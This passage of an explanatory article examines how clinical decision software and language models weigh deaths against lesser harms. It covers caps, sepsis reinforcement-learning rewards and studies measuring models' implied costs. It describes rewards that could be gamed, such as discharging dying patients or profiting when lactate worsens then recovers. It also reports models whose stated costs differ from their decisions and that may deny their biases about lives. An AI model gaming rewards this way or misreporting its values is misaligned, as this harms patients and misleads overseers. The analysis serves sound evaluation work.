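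The two versions give different answers when the facts change. Suppose a new anticoagulant protects equally well but causes four extra non-disabling events per 100 patients instead of eight. Software that works from costs will recommend it to patients with at least about three-eighths of the man's risk. Software with a fixed threshold will keep withholding it from patients with between three-eighths and three-quarters of his risk until someone updates the threshold. The software should calculate the threshold from the costs and display it, because doctors can check a threshold more easily than a list of costs.

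### The price implied by a cap

Many people would rather set a limit on the number of deaths than assign a cost to each one. Suppose a drug prevents disabling strokes but sometimes causes a fatal bleed, and a clinic has five groups of 1,000 patients who might take it. The figures are invented.

| Group | Strokes prevented | Deaths caused | Strokes prevented per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 20 |
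| B | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The clinic allows at most eight expected deaths and wants to prevent as many strokes as it can within that limit. It should therefore treat patients in order of strokes prevented per expected death, starting with the highest. Treating groups A, B and C accounts for six expected deaths, and the remaining two allow the clinic to treat half of group D.

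Among the last patients admitted, treatment prevents three strokes per death. Raising the cap by one death would prevent three more strokes, so by keeping the cap, the clinic acts as if a death is as bad as three strokes. Software with no cap and a penalty of three strokes per death would also treat groups A, B and C and refuse group E, but treating and refusing group D would score equally. With a cap of ten deaths, the clinic would treat all of group D, and the implied penalty would be between two and three strokes per death.

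Mathematicians express this with a Lagrangian, which turns a limit into a penalty:

strokes prevented − λ × (deaths caused − cap).

Here λ is the cost of a death, which is 3 in this example. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in intensive care. It rewards software for stabilising the patient, subtracts λ times a measure of treatment intensity, and describes the result as the Lagrangian of a constrained problem.

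When a clinic caps the number of deaths, the cap determines how many strokes the drug must prevent to justify each death, and that number can change without anyone noticing. If the clinic doubles in size but keeps its cap of eight, groups A and B account for six deaths and the remaining two cover only a third of group C. The number of strokes rises from three to four, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad a death is. A loose cap is worse. At the clinic's original size, all five groups together risk 14 deaths, so a cap of 20 would let the software treat everyone, and could even let it add a group in which the drug prevented one stroke and caused five deaths.

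A cap on each patient's own risk causes a different problem because it ignores how much the patient would benefit. A limit of 0.3% would exclude a patient whose risk of a fatal bleed is 1%, even if the drug lowered his risk of a disabling stroke by 10 percentage points. Relative to his risk of death, he would benefit more than anyone in group B.

Caps still have two advantages. A hospital can publish a cap, and patients can compare it with the number of deaths without understanding expected loss. The comparison should allow for chance, because a hospital that averages eight deaths a year will have 12 or more in about one year in nine. A cap also protects patients if the penalty for a death is set too low. If a programmer types 0.3 instead of 3, software with only a penalty will treat all five groups and cause 14 deaths, while a cap would stop it at eight. But a cap can't help if the penalty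 is too high and the software withholds a useful drug.

A clinic can get both advantages by using the elicited cost for ordinary decisions and setting a cap on deaths somewhat above the number it expects. If the software reaches the cap, the elicited cost or the estimated risks are probably wrong, and someone should review them.

### Rewards in the AI Clinician

Software for a single prescription makes one decision, but patients in intensive care need a series of them. In reinforcement learning, software learns to make such a series by trial and error, using numerical rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become a standard test of this method. Doctors must keep adjusting intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care*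 reports hospital mortality of over 40% for septic shock, the form of sepsis in which fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) presented the best-known early system, the AI Clinician. It learned from hospital records which of 25 combinations of doses to recommend every four hours. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died, and nothing else affected its score.

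Apart from a small discount for later rewards, the expected score is 100 − 200 × the risk of death. Only the ratios between costs affect a decision, so counting every other outcome as zero matters much more than the size of the rewards.

The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, defended their choice of 90-day survival in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The paper replies to Jeter and colleagues, who had wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. The developers said they chose survival because it is what matters to patients, and they cited trials in which aiming for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They agreed that avoiding low blood pressure is important, but said that nobody knows which blood pressure is best.

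Converting the points back into deaths helps check the results. The developers estimated that their software would score 84.5 on hospital records it had not learned from, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. After discounting, survival is worth about 87 points in a record of typical length. A score of 84.5 would therefore mean that fewer than 2% of patients died, whereas 16% of the patients in those records died in hospital. Such a large improvement is hard to believe. Komorowski and colleagues accept that judging new treatment rules from old records is very difficult, and say the system is nowhere near ready for clinical use.

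### Harms that count as zero

A reward given only at death or discharge leaves out lesser harms altogether, whereas lexical priority uses them to break ties. If two ways of treating sepsis save equally many lives but one leaves 500 more patients per 10,000 on permanent dialysis, the AI Clinician's rewards would score them equally. Xu and colleagues warn of a "Pyrrhic victory", in which software achieves survival through aggressive treatment. The AI Clinician would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and its rewards counted any harm from the extra drugs only if it affected survival.

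*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that designers are less likely to get such a simple reward wrong than a complicated one. But the software then gets only one piece of feedback per patient, after dozens of decisions, so it needs far more data to learn which decisions helped.

The designer also has to decide which deaths count. Xu and colleagues count only deaths before discharge from intensive care in their comparison systems, because they think software should not be penalized for a death 60 days later that it could not control. But among the patients whose records trained the AI Clinician, 7.4% died in intensive care and 18.9% died within 90 days. Counting only the deaths in intensive care would assign no cost to about 60% of the deaths within 90 days, and software could lower its total cost by discharging patients who were about to die.

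### What newer systems reward

Most recent systems also give rewards during treatment. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death, with smaller penalties for signs that the patient is getting worse. These signs include the SOFA score, which measures organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The table converts the penalties into fractions of a death.

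| Event | Points lost | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Death instead of survival | 30 | 1 |
| Breaking a sepsis guideline | 10 | 0.33 |
| Lactate rises by 1 unit in one step | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| SOFA score rises by 1 point | 0.125 | 0.004 |

By these numbers, breaking a guideline is a third as bad as a death. If breaking one cut a patient's risk of death from 30% to zero, the software would gain 9 points and lose 10, so it should follow the guideline and leave the risk at 30%. The paper introduces the penalty to discourage clinically implausible actions. That aim is sensible, but a 10-point penalty is very high.

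Another flaw in the lactate penalty is that the software can gain points when a patient gets worse and then recovers. This happens because the penalty levels off for large changes, to stop lactate from outweighing survival. If lactate rises by 3 units in one step, the software loses 1.99 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three steps, the software earns 1.52 points each time, or 4.57 in total. Lactate is back where it started, but the software has gained 2.58 points.

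Xu and colleagues describe a known way to prevent this. The designer gives each state of the patient a score and makes each intermediate reward the change in that score, with the new score discounted like any later reward. The rewards then cancel when a patient gets worse and recovers, and they can't change which treatment is best. This works well when the intermediate rewards are only hints to speed up learning. Xu and colleagues deliberately give up this guarantee because they don't think survival alone defines good treatment. A designer should therefore state which rewards are hints and which are real costs, since only the costs need eliciting. Xu and colleagues describe the weights in current systems as largely ad hoc.

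Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained software to decide when to add a second vasopressor. The reward it was trained to maximize combined deaths in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score and the dose of the first vasopressor, each multiplied by a coefficient the researchers set beforehand. The software would have started the second drug in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It scored 31 points more than the doctors, but these points can't be read as lives saved because they mix deaths with laboratory results.

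A separate analysis found that patients had 19% lower odds of dying when their doctors did what the software would have recommended. The doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records omit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care director Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study doesn't show that such software makes better decisions than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues also repeated their analyses with equal weights for every part of the reward. This helps show whether the recommendations depend on the weights, although choosing equal weights is also a value judgement.

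In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derived a reward function from doctors' discharge summaries. They used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 (a rapid and perhaps avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On a sample of 150 summaries, the model's scores agreed with clinicians' scores about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another. The researchers then trained the reward function to rank patients in the same order as the model's scores.

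This reward distinguishes good survival from bad, but the scale itself influences how bad a death is treated as being. Training requires the same margin between a 2 (death after a long illness) and a 3 (survival with severe complications) as between a 4 (partial recovery) and a 5 (good recovery). The clinicians used the same five categories, so their agreement doesn't show that these gaps are equally important. Patients spent more days free of organ support when their doctors had treated them much as the software would have, but Tan and colleagues stress that this is an association, not proof of an effect.

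Other designers replace death with a marker of it. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on the SOFA score for organ failure, describing it as more suitable than an outcome known only at the end. Designers who do this should check that death still has a cost of its own. If software loses points for every hour of organ failure and none for a death, it loses fewer points when a patient dies early than when one recovers slowly. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) adds a safety limit on lactate, because high lactate is associated with higher mortality. But a treatment can lower lactate without saving anyone, so this limit does not cap the risk of death.

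### When the cost is uncertain

Wang and colleagues' 95% interval for the weight of a non-disabling event implies that a death is as bad as 4.5 to 7.1 such events. Suppose a clinic widens this range to 4 to 8 because it has doubts about the survey. The right choice for the man with atrial fibrillation changes at 4.2, which is inside the wider range. The next table shows how much harm the anticoagulant prevents overall, measured in non-disabling events per 100 patients, for him and for a patient with 70% of his risks of death and disability.

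| | If a death is as bad as 4 events | If a death is as bad as 8 events |
|---|---|---|
| The man | −0.3 | +7.3 |
| Patient at 70% of his risk | −2.6 | +2.7 |

For the man, prescribing the drug could only be a small mistake, but withholding it could be a large one, so the software should recommend treatment if he can't answer questions. For the other patient, the choice changes at a ratio of about 6.0, and either choice could do real harm.

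If the patient can answer, the doctor should ask him whether he is above or below 4.2 or 6.0, since he has to agree to the drug anyway.

Collecting more survey answers will narrow the range if it is wide because the survey was small. If it is wide because patients differ, more answers will only describe the differences more precisely, and the clinic has to ask each patient.

The clinic can estimate the value of better information about the ratio. Suppose every ratio from 4 to 8 is equally likely. For patients like the man, knowing the right ratio would save only about 0.008 events per 100 patients, because prescribing is almost always correct. For patients at 70% of his risk, it would save 0.65 per 100. In a health service with 2,000 patients in each group, that is at most 0.15 events in the first group and 13 in the second, so a new survey could be worth its cost only for the lower-risk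 group.

The risks are uncertain too. If the drug causes between 6 and 10 extra events per 100 patients, the man's flip point could be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.2. The software should vary the risks and the costs together, and report which of them could change its recommendation.

The software should refer a case to a doctor when a wrong choice could do substantial harm and the patient can't settle the question. A clinic might refer any such case in which both options could do more harm than one event per 100 patients. Under that rule, the software would recommend the drug for the man and refer the patient at 70% of his risk. It should also refer patients who refuse to trade a death against lesser harms, who contradict themselves, or who differ a lot from the people in the trials or the survey. Referral has a drawback, because a patient who waits a month for a decision goes without the drug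 for that month.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A hospital may want to know whether software is worth using before everyone has agreed on a cost ratio. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which compares treatment rules over a range of ratios. For each treatment threshold p, the analyst calculates

net benefit = (sick patients treated / all patients) − (well patients treated / all patients) × p / (1 − p).

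The last factor is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a threshold of 2%, 49 needless treatments cancel out the benefit of treating one sick patient.

Rules A and B from the earlier comparison can serve as an example. Of 10,000 patients, 200 were sick. Rule A treated 160 of the sick and 300 of the well, and rule B treated 180 and 700. At a threshold of 2%, the net benefit of rule B is

180 / 10,000 − (700 / 10,000) × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.0166.

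This is as good as treating 166 sick patients per 10,000 and no well ones. The table gives the corresponding figure for other thresholds, and the figure for treating nobody is always zero.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Rule A | Rule B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 159 | 179 | 180 |
| 1% | 99 | 157 | 173 | 101 |
| 2% | 49 | 154 | 166 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 144 | 143 | −316 |
| 10% | 9 | 127 | 102 | −889 |

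A decision curve plots each column against the threshold. Rule B becomes better than rule A above the ratio of 20 found earlier, so doctors who put the ratio anywhere from 25 to 100 can all choose rule B without agreeing on the ratio. Treating everyone is best only when the ratio is extremely high.

These two rules always lead to the same patients being treated. *Decision curve analysis* explains that when software gives each patient a probability, the threshold determines both who is treated and how much each needless treatment counts. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate as well as in the right order. If the software reports 1% for patients whose risk is really 3%, they will go untreated at a threshold of 2%, even if the software ranks every patient perfectly.

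The range of thresholds should come from people's views about how bad the harms are, but often it doesn't. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tests thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because these are above the usual rate of bleeding. That range covers people who think missing a bleed is 4 to 19 times as bad as watching a patient more closely. A surgeon who thinks it is 50 times as bad would need results for a threshold of about 2%, which is outside the range tested.

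Averaging over the range can also mislead. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses thresholds from 5% to 50% and proposes adding up the net benefit across such a range. Half of that range is above 27.5%, so half the weight goes to people who think a missed case is less than 2.6 times as bad as a needless treatment.

Researchers who study rare deaths often collect all the patients who died and only a sample of those who survived. This makes needless treatments look rarer than they are. If a test set for rules A and B included all 200 sick patients but only 200 of the 9,800 well ones, rule B would appear clearly better at a threshold of 5%, even though rule A is slightly better. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses this by weighting the patients to represent the whole population.

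Researchers disagree about who should read the curves. Some think researchers should use them to decide whether doctors should use the software at all, without showing doctors the curves. Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose that a doctor find her own threshold and look up which strategy is best there. Their approach is more useful when the curves cross at a ratio that people disagree about, as these curves do at 20.

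### What to write down

Kalimouttou and colleagues put the coefficients of their reward in an online supplement, where another researcher can find them. A clinic should publish the evidence for its costs as well as the numbers. An entry for the man's anticoagulant could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cost | One death is as bad as 5.6 non-disabling events |
| Definition | Minor bleeds, major bleeds without lasting disability, and non-disabling strokes and heart attacks, over three years |
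| Source and funding | Wang and colleagues' survey; the maker of edoxaban paid for it |
| Date of the answers | January to March 2023 |
| Population | 307 people with atrial fibrillation in China, Taiwan and South Korea, average age 48 |
| Method | Discrete choice experiment, mixed logit model |
| Range | 4.5 to 7.1 (95% interval); the clinic uses 4 to 8 |
| Flip point for this patient | 4.2, with disabilities at fixed fractions of a death |
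| Decision and review | Who adopted the number, who objected and why, and when the clinic will review it |

Each line gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the age of the respondents or the breadth of the category. If the clinic uses a cap, it should publish the cost that the cap implies and recalculate it every year. A cost written into a language model's instructions should come with the same entry.

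The software should also save the costs and risks it used for each recommendation. If the clinic later decides that a death is as bad as 10 events instead of 5.6, it can find the patients who went without the drug under the old number and offer it to them.

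## Language models as decision-makers and as stand-in respondents

Language models, the software behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, and nobody programs their trade-offs directly. If a clinic asks one whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, the answer implies a cost of a death, just as a doctor's decision does. Writing a cost into the model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. Researchers have started to measure the costs models apply and to test whether models could answer surveys in place of people.

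### Inferring a model's costs

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a form of inverse decision theory to OpenAI's GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The models had to decide whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic.

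For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability of the condition. In a separate prompt with the same description, they asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They then used a logit model to find the costs of a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions. Prescribing records do not show how likely the doctor thought the condition was.

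Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing the disease, 9p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. To minimize expected loss, a model should rule the disease out when p is below 5.6%, defer between 5.6% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. A researcher who sees a model's decisions switch at those two points can work out the ratios between the three losses.

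Yamin and colleagues also asked each model to state the costs. They then counted how many of the model's decisions had the lowest expected loss, given its own probabilities and a particular set of costs. For the last column, they included the true probability of the condition in the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

| | Fit the costs the model stated | Fit the costs inferred from its decisions | Fit the inferred costs, with true probabilities supplied |
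|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |

All the models tended to state a higher cost for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general made little difference for GPT-5 at high reasoning, and made the stated and implied costs match less closely for DeepSeek-R1.

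The wording of the prompts may explain part of the mismatch. The researchers asked what the costs should be, not which costs the model was using. In the decision prompt, they asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition, which literally means a probability above 50%. A model that answers literally will appear to treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, whatever costs it states. The comparison also favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions.

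A high score can also be uninformative, because models deferred almost every time in some tasks and a deferral cost near zero fits that behaviour very well. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions and the stated costs matched none.

When the researchers added random errors of about 10% on average to the models' probabilities, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. But this check doesn't cover errors that all go in the same direction, such as overestimating every risk.

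None of these costs is the cost of a death, which would also depend on how many missed cases are fatal.

### Consistent decisions with the wrong costs

The 99% for GPT-5 at high reasoning shows that its decisions followed a consistent rule once it had the true probabilities. It doesn't show that the costs behind the rule were right, because the researchers inferred them from the same decisions. Software that counted a death as no worse than a non-disabling event would score 100% by withholding the anticoagulant from the man with atrial fibrillation every time.

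The inferred costs also changed when the researchers supplied the probabilities, although being told the probability of disease shouldn't change how a doctor values the outcomes. Models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to the cost of a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether they could predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it were given the true probabilities. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement when they assumed that the model's costs stayed the same, and 0.75 when they used its new costs. A clinic that gives a model better risk estimates therefore can't assume that the model's trade-offs will stay the same.

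### Telling a model which costs to use

The researchers next wrote the three costs into the prompt and inferred the costs again. They measured how far the inferred costs had moved towards the stated ones on a logarithmic scale. If a model's decisions originally implied that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt set the ratio at eight, a new ratio of four would be halfway there.

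The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and in 25% at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the most wrong-direction moves of the four, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Some of the wrong-direction moves may be noise, since a ratio that starts close to the target can easily move away from it. Still, a clinic can't rely on an instruction that may do the opposite of what was intended.

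A clinic can test this before it uses a model. Suppose it instructs the model to treat a death as being as bad as 5.6 non-disabling events. It can then present the man's case many times, multiplying the drug's benefits by factors from 0.2 to 3 while keeping the eight extra events unchanged. If the model follows the instruction and gives disabilities their usual weights relative to death, it should start recommending the drug when the benefits are about 0.75 times their original size. If it starts only at 1.5 times, its decisions imply that a death is as bad as 2.8 events, half the number in the instructions.

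It would be safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to make the trade-off. The model can extract the patient's age, diagnoses and test results from the notes, and the software can then estimate the risk of each outcome and multiply it by that outcome's cost.

The same caution applies when a patient states his own values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) studies how models respond to such statements. Its prompt instructs the model to take the patient's preferences into account, rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive its recommended treatment is, and report whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. A model can report an influence that did not happen, so a better test is to change only the patient's stated values and see whether the recommendation changes.

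### Exchange rates between lives

A model's choices may also imply that some people's deaths are worse than others'. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives in different countries. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, then fitted a curve for each country:

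utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b can differ between countries. The exchange rate between two countries is calculated from the numbers of lives that have equal utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

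The ratio of ten to one is harder to interpret than it looks. If a is the same for both countries,

American lives per Japanese life = e^(difference in b / a).

If the difference in b is 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 to one when a is 1, but 12 to one when a is 0.2. A small a means that the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, as people's answers did when researchers asked about birds drowning in oil ponds. A large exchange rate could therefore reflect a strong preference between countries or a weak response to the number of lives.

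A logarithmic curve also conflicts with expected loss, which counts every death equally. On this curve, saving 2 lives instead of 1 adds as much value as saving 200 instead of 100. A clinic that used it to choose a rule for 10,000 patients would give the hundredth death prevented about a hundredth of the weight of the first.

To check that the utilities were stable, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording and labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. GPT-4o's utilities for a general set of outcomes remained highly correlated across these versions. But two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still give quite different exchange rates, especially when a is small.

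The experiment didn't test medical decisions, and its exchange rates compare numbers of lives rather than small risks of death. A model's answers to these questions might favour one country's lives while it still recommends the same drug to patients of every nationality. A clinic can check by giving the model records for an American and a Japanese patient that differ only in nationality. The check can use cases where the benefit is close to the point where the recommendation changes, because a bias could change the recommendation there even if it has no effect on easy cases.

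### Matching one doctor's priorities

If a clinic can't state its values as numbers, it might give the model examples of a doctor's decisions instead. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) tested this on triage, the task of deciding which patient to see first. Kohane, a physician, chose between the two patients in each of 200 invented pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged the same pairs three times, then did so again after seeing his decisions on 100 other pairs.

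He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. His Alignment Compliance Index adds up two changes:

index = change in agreement with the doctor + λ × change in agreement between the model's own runs.

The weight λ controls how much consistency matters, and Kohane set it to 1. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which he told GPT-4o to choose the patient who would gain more quality-adjusted life years.

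| | Agreement with the doctor | Agreement between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to maximise life years | 0.17 → 0.09 | −0.14 → 1.00 | 1.07 |

The examples helped one model and made the other two worse. In the last row, GPT-4o got its highest score even though it agreed with the doctor less than before, because it had become perfectly consistent with itself. This is a weakness in the index. A clinic should report agreement and consistency separately, since consistency is of little use if the decisions are wrong.

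Small changes in the doctor's priorities also affected the index. In another test, patients came from three groups with increasingly serious illnesses, and GPT-4o had an index of 0.31 when given examples from the doctor. When Kohane changed the correct answers to put anyone with eye pain first, the index fell to −0.48.

Kohane warns that his sample is too small to rank the models for triage. He was also the only doctor whose judgement the study used, and another doctor might have disagreed with many of his choices. The method could be adapted to prescribing, but a list of yes-or-no decisions doesn't specify the cost of a death. A model might match the doctor's decisions in ordinary cases and still weigh a death very differently from the doctor when a drug kills one patient in 10,000.

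### Models in place of survey respondents

To reduce political bias in a language model, Mazeika and colleagues trained it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Each member was a language model given a profile based on US census data. If simulated people answered like real ones, researchers could survey patients' values at almost no cost.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with those of 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population. Each participant read pairs of life stories, from birth to death, and chose the life they would prefer to live. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned good health or hardship at work. GPT-5.4 faced the same choices and answered either immediately or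 after reasoning. The human results had not yet been published, so the model is unlikely to have learned them from its training data.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. A model can therefore predict a stranger's choice better than another stranger can, but picking the more popular option would be enough to do this. If 80% of people prefer one life, 20% prefer the other, and nobody makes mistakes, two random people will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while software that always picks the majority's choice will agree with 80% of people.

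Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly prefer in 86 to 92% of pairs. They also estimate that about 20% of people disagree with the majority on an average pair, and the model's answers mostly leave this minority out. When shown the same pair twice, the model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with 74% for people. Asking it 1,000 times is therefore more like asking one very consistent person 1,000 times than surveying 1,000 patients. In the myeloma survey, 28% of patients chose on the risk of death alone, and a stand-in that gives only the majority's answer would miss them.

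The trade-offs are more relevant to the cost of a death than the predictions are. The next table, calculated from the published estimates, compares how much GPT-5.4 and people valued a longer life and avoiding hardship at work, relative to income.

| | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% more than people | 127% more |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% less | 75% more |

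When the model answers immediately, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning before answering makes it better at predicting people's choices, but the difference for a longer life is then too large to be due to chance. So a model can predict choices well and still give the wrong cost ratio.

An error of this size could change a prescription. If patients like the man thought a death was as bad as three non-disabling events, he should not take the anticoagulant, because the ratio is below the flip point of 4.2. A stand-in that overstated the ratio by 45% would put it at 4.35, which is high enough to favour the drug.

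The order of the options is another source of error. In an earlier test with GPT-4o, swapping the order of the two stories changed the model's reported probability of choosing one by about 11 percentage points when it strongly favoured one story, and by about 28 points when it was close to indifferent. Most methods for eliciting the cost of a death depend on finding the point of indifference, where this error is largest. A researcher should ask every question in both orders and average the answers.

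Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using models to complement human surveys, for example to test questions cheaply before asking people. For a choice experiment on anticoagulants, a model could help find confusing descriptions or pairs of options with an obvious answer. The costs assigned to outcomes should come from patients, or at least from a model whose answers researchers have checked against patients' answers to the same questions.

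The study doesn't test rare deaths. Everyone in the stories dies between the ages of 60 and 90, and the stories give no probabilities. The researchers avoided asking about small risks because people find them hard to judge. The results therefore show roughly how the model trades years of life against income, but not how it would treat a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

### Predicting what one patient would want

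After a severe stroke, the man might be unable to say what treatment he wants. Doctors would then usually ask a relative what he would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that had put the same hypothetical treatment choices to patients and to the people who would decide for them. These surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

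Software might be better at predicting a patient's wishes. In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed basing the prediction on the preferences of similar patients. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that uses a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and past medical decisions.

Accuracy above 68% would not be enough to show that such a system is good. Suppose 80 of 100 unconscious patients would want a treatment and 20 would refuse it. Treating everyone would match the patients' wishes 80% of the time but override all 20 who would refuse. Dying without a wanted treatment may be much worse than receiving an unwanted one, or the reverse, so researchers should report how often a system makes each mistake.

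They should also report how often patients give the same answer when asked the same question again. In the life-story survey, people answered as if they chose at random about 30% of the time. Even software that predicted everyone's true preferences perfectly would have matched only about 85% of their answers, because half of the random answers would go against those preferences.

It is also unclear how much personal information helps. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like longevity and risk. Neither set of information brought the model's answers meaningfully closer to people's preferences. Training a model on years of someone's writing might work better than adding a few facts to a prompt, but that would need to be tested separately.

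A relative can also explain her answer, and may know that the man changed his mind last month. A doctor who uses a prediction should ask the relative first and show her the prediction afterwards, so that it doesn't influence her answer. If her answer differs from the prediction, the doctor can ask what each is based on.

### A test for rare deaths

A researcher who wants to use a model's answers about small risks of death should test it on such risks. One way is to ask different patients how many weeks without nausea would justify taking a drug with a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and to ask the model each question in a separate conversation.

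Suppose patients would accept death risks of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% only to avoid at least 200, 60 and 20 weeks of nausea respectively. These answers are inconsistent, because they make a death as bad as 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 weeks of nausea. A language model might give the same answers because it learned from people who make the same mistake. Or it might answer 200, 20 and 2 weeks because it scales the weeks in proportion to the risk. Its answers would then be consistent, but they would match the patients' only at the largest risk. The researcher would still have to ask patients whether they accept the model's answers for the smaller risks.

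The results will apply only to the version tested. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta have released newer models than the ones in these studies, and those may apply different costs. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5.4 because an undated one can change without notice. A clinic should also use a dated version, and repeat its tests before switching to another.
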